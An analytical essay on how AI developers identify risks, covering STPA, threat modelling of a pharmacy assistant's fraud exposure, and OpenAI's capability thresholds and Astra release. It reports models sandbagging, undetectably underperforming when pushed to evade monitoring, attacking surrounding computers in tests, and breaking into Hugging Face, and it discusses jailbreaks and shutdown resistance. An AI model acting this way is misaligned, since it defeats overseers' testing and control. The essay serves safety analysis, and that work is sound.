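The best-known evidence for STPA in software comes from Google. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) cites a pilot in which two engineers found defects while working part-time for five months. Doing the analysis at the start reportedly "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". If that is right, it is a good result for that much work, but the judgement was made in hindsight, and John Thomas, one of the pilot report's two authors, also co-wrote the *STPA Handbook*.

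Falzone and Treynor Sloss describe an incident at Google, where software automatically reduced the computing quota of any internal service that consistently used less than its allowance. Reducing a quota below what the service needs is an unsafe control action of the "given wrongly" form. Engineers had paid close attention to the formula for adjusting quotas, but less to the complicated calculation of how much each service was using. In 2021 that calculation gave too low a figure for a critical service. The software delayed the reduction for several weeks so that somebody could step in, but nobody received a warning that it was pending. The cut then took effect and caused a major outage.

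The example shows how STPA directs people to feedback, both to the software and to the staff who were supposed to intervene. It is weaker evidence that STPA can find dangerous states in advance, because nobody was looking for this one before the outage. The article's broader claim is more relevant to that: Google's engineers have since analysed some of the company's most complex systems, taking "engineer-weeks" for each, and found hundreds of scenarios before they caused an outage. The article doesn't report how many of those scenarios would ever have happened, or how many a good engineer would have found without STPA.

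Google's systems are conventional software, in which people can trace a decision to particular lines of code. Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026), in *RL-STPA*, adapted the method for reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error. The network has no separate parts to put in a diagram, so they divided the task into phases instead of dividing the controller into components. For a simulated delivery drone, the phases were navigation, obstacle avoidance and landing. They applied the four forms to each phase, then disturbed the simulation to see which unsafe actions appeared.

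In still air, the drone got past a single tree on every flight. By the usual measure that is a perfect score, but it had broken the 0.25-metre minimum separation, which the analysis had listed as a hazard. With a cluster of three trees, success fell to 90%. Wind had a larger effect:

| Wind speed | Successful flights past one tree |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 2.25 m/s | 100% |
| 4.5 m/s | 95% |
| 9 m/s | 55% |
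| 18 m/s | 40% |

Senczyszyn and colleagues conclude that the drone is safe to use in winds of up to 4.5 m/s, in conditions close to those it trained in. Their samples are too small to support that, because each rate appears to come from 20 flights, and one failure in 20 is compatible with a true failure rate above 20%. The sharp drop at 9 m/s is better supported, so strong wind is a region that needs attention. The researchers added wind to the drone's training but left the results for future work. They also acknowledge that people still have to define the phases by hand, that the tests may miss rare cases, and that a simulation may not match real flight.

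Mylius argues for extending STPA to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. In 2025, the developers' published safety frameworks mentioned workshops, expert discussions and forecasting, but no systematic method for finding hazards. Mylius worked through all four steps of STPA for a published scenario in which an AI agent does research inside an AI company. The analysis found causes that combined technical weaknesses with human and organisational ones, including cases where everything worked as designed. Mylius concludes that STPA can identify causes that unstructured methods may miss. The caution is warranted because the evidence is a single example worked through on paper. Mylius recommends that a company have one or two people try the method on one threat, compare their findings with those of its current process, and record the cost.

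### Cost

STPA takes effort to learn. Holthaus, in *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google*, reports that a two-day class was too short to teach people to draw a useful control structure. Google then built a three-day workshop on the whole method. Registration filled within days, but about half of the registrants attended, and most attendees did not go on to analyse their own systems. Google had this difficulty even though it wanted more of its engineers to use STPA, so a pharmacy chain will probably need outside help.

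Mylius replies that a team can start with the worst losses and reuse much of its work when the system changes, and that defects cost more to fix later. An analysis can also be small. *STPA for Program Management* (2025) describes one for a programme that curated training materials on generative AI. Three people each spent about an hour a week on it for four months, or about 50 hours in total, and the presenters called the result accurate but "not exhaustive". If each of the pharmacy's 2,000 monthly reviews takes three minutes, reviewing takes 100 hours a month. A small STPA would therefore take about as many hours as two weeks of reviewing, and it could change where the pharmacy directs its reviews for years.

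### What the analysts don't think of

A deeper objection comes from *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025), which says that traditional safety assurance requires people to know most of the relevant safety facts in advance. Autonomous systems, however, meet situations that nobody specified, in surroundings that change after launch.

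The *STPA Handbook* claims that the four forms of unsafe control action are "provably complete". That may well be true of the forms, but the claim doesn't cover the contexts in which an action is unsafe. An analyst who considers "given wrongly" will look for circumstances in which a repeat order would be harmful, but nothing in the method supplies the possibility that a hospital changed the dose last week. Somebody has to know that hospitals do this and that the news travels slowly. The drone study also relied on a person to put wind on the list of disturbances.

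The problem is worse for conversation than for orders. "Place a repeat order" depends on only a few facts, and a pharmacist could probably list most of its dangerous contexts in an afternoon. Although "answer a question" is also a single command, its contexts include everything a customer might ask, and the four forms do less to narrow them down. STPA is therefore likely to be most useful for an assistant's actions, while the assistant's answers will need other methods as well.

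The control diagram can also leave out an action, which then gets no row in the table, so the analysts never consider how it could go wrong. Defenders reply that the steps overlap enough to catch some omissions. The *STPA Handbook* says analysis can begin with an incomplete diagram and will help to reveal missing feedback. If an analyst finds a dangerous action that matches no listed hazard, the list of hazards is probably incomplete. Holthaus reports that Google's engineers, looking at a diagram of only four boxes, immediately noticed that one controller lacked the information it needed for its decisions.

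Those checks work best when the missing piece connects to something already on the page. They would help the pharmacy notice that hospital changes never reach the record, but they are much less likely to reveal a person nobody thought to include. The customer in the diagram described above wants the right medicine, and every row of the table concerns an honest request that goes wrong. Someone who has stolen a customer's password to get sedatives can also type "yes, the usual", and the record may be up to date.

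## How does threat modelling find critical regions?

The risk formula given earlier depends on a region's share of inputs, which the chain can estimate from its logs as long as people use the assistant honestly. But an attacker chooses the input: a thief who wants sedatives will log in to a stolen account, type whatever seems most likely to get an order placed, and try another account if that fails. A region with almost no ordinary traffic can therefore still be one of the most dangerous.

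Attackers can also repeat a request many times. Suppose one kind of request gets past the assistant's checks once in 1,000 tries. If ten honest customers make it each month, the chain should expect about one failure every eight years. An attacker with a script could make 3,000 tries in a day, with a 95% chance that at least one succeeds. By the rule of three, a tester needs about 3/p trials without a failure to rule out a failure rate of p with 95% confidence, because an attacker making that many tries would have a 95% chance of success at that rate. This assumes the tries are independent. An attacker who learns from each refusal will need fewer, while locking the account after five refusals makes the attack much slower.

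*Threat modelling* starts from what such a person wants and works out what they would need from the system. AI developers adapted it from cybersecurity and national security, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). The Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

### From an attacker to a region

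An analyst begins with an *actor*, a particular kind of person or group with a goal and limited money, skill and access. The analyst lists in order every task the actor must complete and estimates how hard each is for that actor today. The hardest task is the *bottleneck*. If the model could make that task easier, the inputs the actor would use to get that help form a critical region.

Bottlenecks matter because every task in the chain has to succeed. Suppose a plan has four independent tasks, and the actor has a 90% chance of succeeding at each of three but only a 5% chance at the fourth. The whole plan then has a 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.05 chance of working, or about 3.6%. Perfect help with one of the easy tasks raises that to about 4%, but help that lifts the hard task to 50% raises it to about 36%. A developer should therefore guard the hard task first, even if questions about the easy ones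 sound more alarming.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) describes how companies model the threat of cyberattacks. They write out the *kill chain*, the sequence of steps in an attack, and state their assumptions about the attacker's tools, skills and resources. They identify the worst outcomes by studying past attacks, such as the NotPetya malware of 2017, and consulting experts. For each scenario, they specify an actor, the weaknesses that actor exploits, the techniques and the likely damage. They then look for the bottlenecks where a model would help the attacker.

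The Forum also suggests linking each threat to particular tests of the model. A company can use the results to design narrow safeguards, such as refusing certain questions about software vulnerabilities or monitoring certain kinds of output more closely. By then the threat model describes regions of input space. The Forum wants companies to keep revising it, because attackers try things that the first exercise missed.

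The Frontier Model Forum's 2025 report says analysts can start with a catastrophe and ask how AI might enable it, or start with what a model can do and ask how someone might misuse it. It recommends doing both.

The choice of actor affects the result, because a step that stops a novice may be routine for an expert. Developers mostly worry about novices. The Frontier Model Forum notes that their frameworks generally have no thresholds for highly skilled, well-funded groups, although those groups may be able to do the most damage. It suggests that part of the reason is that these groups may gain less from the tools at first. It leaves open how to compare giving a little help to thousands of novices with giving a lot of help to one attacker.

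### Starting from outcomes

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* is among the more detailed public accounts of how a developer does threat modelling. Meta starts with the catastrophic outcomes it wants to prevent, because these change less than models do. It then describes *threat scenarios*, the ways each outcome could happen, and lists *enabling capabilities*, the abilities a model would need to contribute. Finally, it designs tests for those abilities.

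One of its outcomes, large-scale fraud and scams, resembles the pharmacy's problem. In the scenario, AI makes scams much cheaper by automating work such as choosing victims, writing to them and moving the money. The capabilities this requires include running tens of thousands of realistic accounts at once and passing funds through chains of accounts without triggering money-laundering checks. To decide what to test, Meta has experts study current fraud and identify the largest bottlenecks that AI could remove. It then uses this threat model to set a capability threshold, the level of performance at each ability that would count as high risk.

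A risk has to meet four criteria to enter the framework:

- **Plausible:** there is a causal path to the outcome, with at least one scenario that testers can simulate.
- **Catastrophic:** the harm is devastating and on a large scale.
- **Net new:** the outcome could not happen at that scale, at that cost or through that actor without general-purpose AI.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** the damage is immediate, or nobody could feasibly put it right.

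Meta uses other processes for harms that build up gradually or that people can partly repair. Most pharmacy fraud would fail the second and fourth criteria, so the chain should use Meta's procedure without its entry requirements. The "net new" criterion is still useful because it excludes regions where the assistant adds nothing to what a criminal could already do.

### Fraudulent prescriptions

The outcome to prevent is someone obtaining a controlled medicine, such as a sedative, by misusing a prescription. The actor has bought 300 stolen passwords and wants tablets to sell. They have a laptop and plenty of time, but know little about pharmacies and could not talk a pharmacist into anything. Suppose too that the chain recently started letting the assistant update delivery addresses.

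| Task | Difficulty without the assistant | What the assistant could add |
|---|---|---|
| Log in as a customer | Easy with a stolen password | Nothing |
| Find accounts with a repeat prescription for a sedative | Slow, because the thief must search each record | A summary of each record in seconds |
| Get the order placed before it is due | Hard, because a pharmacist would ask questions | Acceptance of a story about a lost parcel |
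| Have it delivered somewhere else | Hard, because staff would phone the customer | A change of address on request |
| Avoid a pharmacist's check | Hard, because the thief doesn't know the rules | An explanation of which orders staff check |
| Sell the tablets | Easy for this actor | Nothing |

The four middle tasks lead to five regions:

- Someone on a device new to the account asks which medicines are on the record.
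- Someone asks for a controlled medicine early and gives a reason that the record cannot confirm.
- Someone changes the delivery address and orders a controlled medicine within the same week.
- Someone asks which orders a pharmacist checks.
- One device asks about the records of several unrelated customers.

Questions about how strong a sedative is or what the tablets look like fail the "net new" criterion because the leaflet in the box answers them, though a team listing suspicious topics would probably have started there. The address region covers orders going to a new address when the customer hasn't moved, which is nearly the reverse of the danger that hazard analysis found, where an order went to an old address after the customer had moved.

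The last region spans many conversations. Each request looks like a customer checking a prescription, so a reviewer who read all 300 separately might see nothing wrong. The chain can recognise the pattern only if it records which device each conversation came from and compares the conversations.

Threat modelling can also help staff use their review budget more efficiently. Suppose 40 conversations a month combine a new address with an order for a controlled medicine. A monthly random sample of 2,000 conversations would include one of them about once a year, but staff could review all 40 with 2% of their budget. Most of the 40 will come from honest people who have just moved, so calling the number already on file would be better than refusing the order.

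The actor could instead be a patient who has become dependent on a sedative and wants more than the doctor allows. This patient uses a familiar device and their own address, so only the requests for early supplies and the questions about checks are likely to reveal them. The pharmacy needs to go through the chain of tasks separately for each actor. It could avoid much of this work by excluding controlled medicines from what the assistant handles, as Doctronic does in Utah, but the assistant would then be less useful to patients who need them.

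### What outside reviewers found

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the published frameworks of 12 AI companies against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A quarter of the total depends on *risk identification*, which they divide into three parts:

- **Known risks (40%):** whether the company covers the main risks in the literature and justifies what it leaves out.
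- **Unknown risks (20%):** whether it commits to looking for new kinds of risk before release, using its own staff and outsiders.
- **Risk modelling (40%):** whether it publishes step-by-step accounts of how harm could occur, explains its method, puts the most severe and probable cases first, and has outsiders validate the result.

The median score for risk identification was 16%, and the range was 7% to 32%. These are the five highest:

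| Company | Known risks | Unknown risks | Risk modelling | Risk identification overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 63% | 0% | 18% | 32% |
| Anthropic | 38% | 0% | 29% | 26% |
| Meta | 18% | 0% | 41% | 23% |
| Google DeepMind | 43% | 0% | 13% | 22% |
| xAI | 25% | 0% | 31% | 22% |

OpenAI came first because it covered and justified its list of dangers well. The risk-modelling score matters more for finding regions, and Meta and xAI scored highest on it. Eight of the 12 companies scored zero for defining a precise modelling method, such as the fault trees described earlier. None published severity and probability scores for its scenarios, so an outsider could not tell why a company had ranked one scenario above another.

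xAI came closest to publishing a list of regions. For biological and chemical weapons, it named five critical steps at which its models should not give detailed help. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, notes that xAI worked with outside specialists on those steps but did not combine them into full scenarios.

The Institute's indicator on risk identification compares the frameworks with the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind described threat modelling in general terms, but none disclosed its specific methods, list of scenarios or complete risk models. It found no published safety framework from DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud.

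These reviewers relied on documents, which is a serious limit. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company may do more than it publishes or less than it promises, and that they scored whether a process exists, not how good it is. Scores also depend on how practices are categorised. The Future of Life Institute lists Meta's expert workshops as a way of finding unknown risks. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta nothing for finding unknown risks, but 63% under another heading for spotting new risks after release. The low scores are good evidence that outsiders can't check the work, but much weaker evidence that companies aren't doing it.

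Both reviews also cover frameworks from 2025, and some of those frameworks have changed since. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) credits Meta with publishing more detail on risk identification and threat modelling. It grades safety frameworks as a whole, and risk identification is one of four indicators. Anthropic received a B-, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C and Meta a C-, and the other five companies received a D or lower.

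### Relying on a few experts

A threat model depends on what its writers know. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that developers have limited evidence about how extreme harms would happen, and that their numbers often come from expert estimates rather than historical data. Meta reports that experts disagree considerably about how AI will develop and how soon, and says it cannot rule out "unknown unknowns".

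Records of past incidents are of limited help. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) points out that many AI incident databases depend on voluntary reports, which may favour events that attracted publicity over those that were most likely or most severe. Similarly, the pharmacy's head pharmacist remembers the frauds that staff caught, but successful ones may have left no trace. Lists of risk categories can also look more complete than they are.

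This objection is stronger against some threat models than others. Prescription fraud is common enough that a pharmacist and a fraud investigator could correct each other and check their claims against the chain's order history. Nobody has comparable experience of AI-assisted catastrophes. Even so, the experts' list is better than none, provided that the developer treats it as a first draft and keeps part of the budget for searching outside it.

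### Secrecy

Meta withholds the detailed steps of its scenarios while it works out how to balance transparency and security. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI-Cyber Workstream* page explains more fully that publications about AI and cyber threats can themselves create security risks, so experts review them before release. The concern is reasonable, because if the pharmacy published its five regions, a thief would learn to wait a week between changing the address and placing the order.

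But that argument is a much stronger reason to withhold the scenarios than to withhold the method. The chain could say how many pharmacists and fraud investigators it consulted, which actors it considered and how it ranked the results without helping a thief. Stelling and colleagues' criteria allow for this by letting companies remove dangerous details from what they publish.

Outside assessors could check the rest in private, but Ziosi and colleagues find no agreement on how much access assessors should have. They also cite research on early AI audits in which the developer chose and paid the assessor, set the scope, and could sometimes block unfavourable results. The public would have little reason to trust a confidential review conducted on those terms.

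### Harm that nobody intends

None of these threat models would include the parent with the adult account, because nobody in that case wants the child to come to harm. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) distinguishes threat modelling from risk modelling because the word "threat" implies a threat actor, and some AI risks have no clear one. Its method still follows a chain of steps but starts from a hazard, which makes it similar to hazard analysis.

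Meta has adapted its approach for loss of control, where the AI system itself may be the source of danger. It asks which safeguards would have to fail first, rather than trying to list every harm that could follow. It concentrates on two safeguards, the ability to evaluate a system before release and the ability to monitor it in operation. One of its scenarios is an AI that behaves well only when it can tell it is being tested. Meta calls threat modelling in this area "nascent". The approach does produce test situations that don't depend on a malicious person, but it would still miss an assistant that makes an unintentional mistake about a dose.

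Threat modelling for deliberate harm has a related weakness. Ziosi and colleagues observe that many companies' frameworks focus on what a model can do and cover less systematically how people deploy it and what it can access. In the pharmacy example, the address region exists only because the chain let the assistant change addresses. This did not make the underlying model more capable, so testing the model alone would not reveal the change.

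## How do capability thresholds set priorities?

Some requests are dangerous only if the model can fulfil them. If a thief asks the pharmacy assistant to break into the chain's prescription database, a model that can't write working attack code can't help, and reviewing such requests would waste the chain's time. Once a model can write that code, the same request belongs to a safety-critical region. The leading AI companies therefore test each new model in a few dangerous subjects and add safeguards when it passes a capability threshold set beforehand.

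The reasoning fits in a formula for the risk that a model adds:

added risk = attempts × (chance of success with the model − chance without it) × severity

If the model doesn't help the attacker, the bracket is zero and safeguards have nothing to prevent, however severe the harm would be. In the four-task plan described earlier, a model that raises the attacker's chance at the hardest task from 5% to 10% doubles the whole plan's chance of working, to 7.3%. Raising it to 20% doubles the plan's chance again. There is no natural boundary between these levels, so the developer has to choose a threshold, and a model just below it is almost as dangerous as one just above it. Choosing the threshold early at least means that nobody has to start debating it when a finished model is waiting for release.

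Capability thresholds suit dangers that grow with a model's ability, but many of the pharmacy's dangers become less likely as its assistant improves. The assistant gives a parent an adult dose because it doesn't ask who will take the medicine, and a more able model would probably ask. If the chain checked children's doses only once its assistant became powerful, it would leave them unchecked while the assistant was most likely to get them wrong.

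### OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers only "severe harm", which the company defines as killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or costing the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI focuses most on *Tracked Categories*, subjects in which it measures every major new model and prepares safeguards. To be tracked, a subject must meet five criteria. Four resemble Meta's, which OpenAI acknowledges as an influence: the risk must be plausible, severe, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable. OpenAI uses its own definition of severe harm and judges what is new against the tools of about 2021. Fifth, the risk must be measurable, meaning that OpenAI can build or adopt tests of abilities that closely track the potential for harm.

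Three subjects qualify, and each has two thresholds. A model reaches *High* if it significantly amplifies an existing route to severe harm, and *Critical* if it could open an unprecedented one.

| Subject | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives novices meaningful help, compared with 2021 tools, in creating a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process through connected equipment without people |
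| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automates finding and exploiting useful flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without people, or invents and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Fully automates AI research, or sustains five times the 2024 rate of progress for several months |

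When a model reaches the High threshold, OpenAI must have safeguards in place before release and security controls during development. At the Critical threshold, it must also have safeguards in place during development, even if it never plans to release the model. If it has not yet specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard, it must halt further development.

The requirements also vary by subject. A model that is High in cybersecurity needs protections against its own misbehaviour before large-scale use inside OpenAI, because a skilled hacking model might get past the monitoring that the company relies on to control every other risk. For a model that is High only in self-improvement, the corresponding table lists just security controls.

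Five further subjects are *Research Categories*. OpenAI thinks they could contribute to severe harm, but they don't meet the criteria:

- carrying out a long series of harmful actions without human direction
- *sandbagging*, or deliberately underperforming in tests
- surviving, copying itself and resisting shutdown
- undermining the safeguards placed on it
- helping someone create a nuclear or radiological threat

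For these, OpenAI promises to develop threat models and better tests, and to publish summaries where feasible.

### Deciding that a model has crossed

OpenAI measures a model's ability in two stages. It first runs automated tests, each with a score chosen in advance to indicate that the model may have reached a threshold. If the result needs checking, experts do a "deep dive", which can include attempts to misuse the model or experiments in a biology laboratory. To approximate what a determined attacker could achieve, the testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses, together with the best available tools. OpenAI treats the result as a lower bound on the model's ability, since someone may later find a better way to use it.

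OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of internal leaders, reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. The company's leadership then decides, and a board committee oversees the decision.

Stein-Perlman (2025), in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, considers this structure more sensible than the previous one but says the framework "isn't much of a commitment", because OpenAI generally does not state how sure it must be that safeguards work. OpenAI requires that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk and leaves its Safety Advisory Group to judge what is sufficient. This gives outsiders less to check than aviation's limit of one minor failure in 1,000 flight hours.

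### The version in force in December 2026

OpenAI published the first version in December 2023 and the second, described above, on 15 April 2025. The second version dropped the two lowest risk levels, which had played no part in decisions. It split "model autonomy" into self-improvement, which OpenAI still tracks, and two research categories. It also made nuclear and radiological threats a research category and removed persuasion. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) assigns persuasion to OpenAI's rules for model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and investigations of misuse.

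Version 2 still appears to be in force, although OpenAI has announced that it will change. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) calls for a "broader approach" that goes beyond the current framework. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that OpenAI thought the framework no longer fitted the systems it was building. Yet OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (17 November 2026) still assesses the same three subjects. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes its conclusion that both models are Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology and chemistry. GPT-6.2 Astra is also the first model OpenAI has released publicly after rating it High in self-improvement.

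OpenAI's practice has changed more than the document has. OpenAI used to monitor mainly the training runs and internal uses it considered riskiest. Since August, it has required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. This rule depends on a model's general ability, so it applies even to work unrelated to the three tracked subjects.

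### Astra and the Critical threshold

GPT-6 Astra is the first model that OpenAI rated Critical in any subject. In July 2026, OpenAI rated its predecessors, the three GPT-5.6 models, High in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry but below High in self-improvement, and gave each model safeguards to match those ratings.

In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026), OpenAI announced that after a few days of testing, it could not rule out that its model Astra had Critical ability in cybersecurity. Without waiting for proof, OpenAI paused work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, limited the model's access to networks and tools, and began monitoring every use of it as an agent.

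OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) provided firmer evidence on 1 September. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. The testers worried that the model might have seen those flaws in training, so they built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. These were in V8, the software that runs web pages' code in Google's Chrome browser. Astra did much better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and used two previously unknown flaws. In work led by experts, it built an attack that took control of a computer when a well-defended browser opened a file. In a well-defended operating system, it combined several flaws to turn an ordinary user's access into full control.

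These are impressive results, but the threshold refers to "many" critical systems, and the published examples involve only a few. OpenAI based its conclusion on its whole investigation, so an outsider can't tell how close the decision was. The company had reason to lean towards caution, because wrongly rating a model below Critical could do far more harm than wrongly rating it Critical. It was also cautious at the lower threshold, High. The *ChatGPT agent System Card* records that in July 2025 OpenAI chose to treat that product as High in biology and chemistry, which activated the matching safeguards.

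For Astra, OpenAI addressed both people who might misuse the model and harmful actions the model might take by itself. These were among the main changes:

- Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of *jailbreaks*, prompts written to get round a model's refusals. GPT-5.6 Sol had refused 59%.
- Accounts that OpenAI considered higher-risk met a broader range of refusals.
- Only a small group of testers could use the most advanced cybersecurity abilities at first, with wider access for defenders to follow.
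- Automated monitors checked the model's reasoning and actions and could stop a task.

An attacker with eight independent tries at a 91.5% refusal rate would have about an even chance of getting past the refusals at least once, so the other layers matter. OpenAI also set traps in a simulated test to see whether a model would attack the surrounding computers instead of doing its assigned task. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol attempted an attack in 56% of tests, and Astra never did.

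OpenAI released Astra on 3 September. It is less clear than the timeline suggests whether the company kept to its own framework. In version 2, OpenAI said it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but in mid-August it was still promising an update. It also did not stop all development. It paused some training for two weeks after an earlier security incident, held back its largest run until 28 August, and continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. On a generous reading, OpenAI specified the necessary safeguards as it went along. The framework would be a stronger constraint if it had contained them beforehand.

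The threshold identified cybersecurity as the subject that needed protection, but OpenAI still had to work out which requests and actions were dangerous. Because a model could misuse its hacking skills during any task that involves tools, OpenAI monitors all such tasks in Astra's public release. It estimates that the similar monitoring it uses internally adds about 20% to the cost of the monitored computing, and it warns that the public version may interrupt work that doesn't appear related to cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the company also accepts that the limits will stop some agencies and businesses from using Astra to fix their own security weaknesses.

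### Other companies and the EU code

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is based on similar reasoning. In May 2025 the company activated its AI Safety Level 3 protections for Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The limits on use concerned only those weapons. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, separating what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

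Google DeepMind calls the thresholds in its Frontier Safety Framework "critical capability levels". It aims to test models often enough to get a warning before one reaches a threshold. In September 2025 it added a level for harmful manipulation, covering models that could systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. OpenAI had removed persuasion from its list five months earlier.

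The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI leaves companies less choice, because it names four risks that they must address: cyber offence, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats. In May, OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets the code and a Californian law. The framework's top two tiers for cyber offence and for CBRN threats closely follow High and Critical.

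| Risk in the EU code | In the Preparedness Framework | In the Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Tracked | Three tiers |
| CBRN threats | Biology and chemistry tracked, the rest under research | Three tiers, mainly for biology and chemistry |
| Loss of control | Self-improvement tracked, related abilities under research | Three tiers, which OpenAI calls partly exploratory |
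| Harmful manipulation | Removed | No tiers, and an exploratory approach |

In the newer document, OpenAI also counts a risk as severe if a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage. The definition of severe harm in its voluntary framework requires a far larger disaster.

### What the criteria leave out

Almost any danger that people have imagined is "plausible" in OpenAI's sense, since the criterion requires only one causal path. It can't identify dangers that nobody has thought of, so a list of tracked subjects omits any danger missing from the threat models behind it.

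Measurability is an odder requirement, because how well a company can test for a danger has no bearing on how bad the danger is. OpenAI says it researches nuclear threats instead of tracking them partly because much of the necessary knowledge is secret, so it cannot fully study the subject outside a classified setting. It also cites physical obstacles, such as obtaining nuclear material, which are a better reason for giving the subject lower priority.

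The best defence of the criterion is that a threshold can't trigger anything if nobody can tell when a model has reached it. But the tests for tracked subjects depend on abilities that OpenAI does not track. A model that is good at sandbagging could score below a threshold it has passed. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra could underperform in tests without detection when testers pushed it to evade monitoring. That is different from a model choosing to underperform, and OpenAI found Astra better behaved overall than its predecessor, but the finding still weakens any argument that a model is safe because its scores are low.

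Developers can underestimate a model for ordinary reasons too. Constantin reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company was not monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, because it had underestimated the model's abilities. OpenAI proposes handling suspected sandbagging by assuming a cautious upper limit on the model's true ability. "We cannot rule it out" is a similar rule, and it is probably the most valuable part of how OpenAI applied the framework to Astra.

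The severity criterion excludes nearly everything that could go wrong at the pharmacy. An assistant that fatally poisoned one child a week would kill 52 in a year, far below the Preparedness Framework's threshold of thousands. It would not reach the newer document's threshold of 50 either, because each death would be a separate incident. OpenAI says its other safety work covers lesser harms, and it set the threshold high so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size. That is reasonable for a company with many other safety processes, but a pharmacy chain that copied the definition would have no safety-critical regions.

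"Net new" also covers old crimes that AI makes much cheaper or puts within reach of people who could not commit them before. The fixed 2021 baseline is sensible because, if OpenAI compared each model with the one before, every step might look small and a danger could build up without ever counting as new. The framework's safeguards are less fixed than its baseline for choosing subjects. If another company releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protections, OpenAI may reduce its own, provided that it announces the change, does not meaningfully increase the overall risk and stays more protective than the other company.

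The requirement that harm be instantaneous or irremediable excludes slow damage that people can still repair. A good argument for this is that slow damage leaves time to respond, so preparing years ahead matters less. But it leaves time only if somebody is measuring the damage. If people gradually stopped trusting public information, for example, the harm might never become obvious at any one moment, and nobody could be sure it was reversible until they had tried to reverse it. Self-improvement could also happen gradually, but OpenAI tracks it on the grounds that a rapid, hard-to-follow acceleration might be irremediable. One could argue similarly for tracking other slow harms, so which harms get tracked depends heavily on who judges what people could repair.

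### The dispute over persuasion

Persuasion was on the original list, and removing it drew more criticism than any other change to the categories. OpenAI states that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion" but does not say which criteria they fail. They seem to meet at least two, since people can describe how a highly persuasive model might cause mass harm, and cheaply persuading millions of people individually was not possible in 2021. It is less clear whether the harm would be severe enough, or whether it would be sudden or permanent.

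OpenAI mainly argues that many of the problems need societal or system-wide solutions, such as laws on labelling AI-generated content. In its later document, the company adds that it can often deal with manipulation better by monitoring a released model than by testing it beforehand. An influence campaign may consist of thousands of ordinary-looking posts, and the pattern of accounts behind them reveals the campaign. The pharmacy had the same problem with the thief who checked 300 customers' records, because no single conversation looked suspicious.

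Another reason to keep persuasion off the list of tracked capabilities is that a developer would have trouble deciding which requests to block if its model crossed a persuasion threshold. A company can refuse to write attacks on computer systems and still offer a useful product, but cover letters, advertisements and health advice all involve persuasion. Each tracked capability also needs its own threat model, tests and safeguards, so a longer list could leave less effort for guarding against biological weapons.

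Mowshowitz (2025), in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, accepts that much of the problem needs a response from society but finds OpenAI's argument unconvincing in extreme cases. In the framework's first version, a model reached the Critical level if it could persuade almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. Mowshowitz doubts that society could cope with such a model even if it tried to prepare, and argues that a preparedness framework is meant to track risks "long before they become problems".

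Critics quoted by Fortune in April 2025 objected for other reasons. Courtney Radsch of the Brookings Institution argued that the decision ignored context, since persuasion may be especially dangerous to children, people who know little about AI and those living under authoritarian governments. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, called the change a mistake given how persuasive language models were becoming, and wondered whether OpenAI was putting revenue first. Radsch's point is stronger because it challenges how the framework measures severity. A definition based on thousands of deaths excludes serious harm to a small, vulnerable group. Etzioni's suspicion about motives may be right, but it doesn't show that persuasion meets the criteria.

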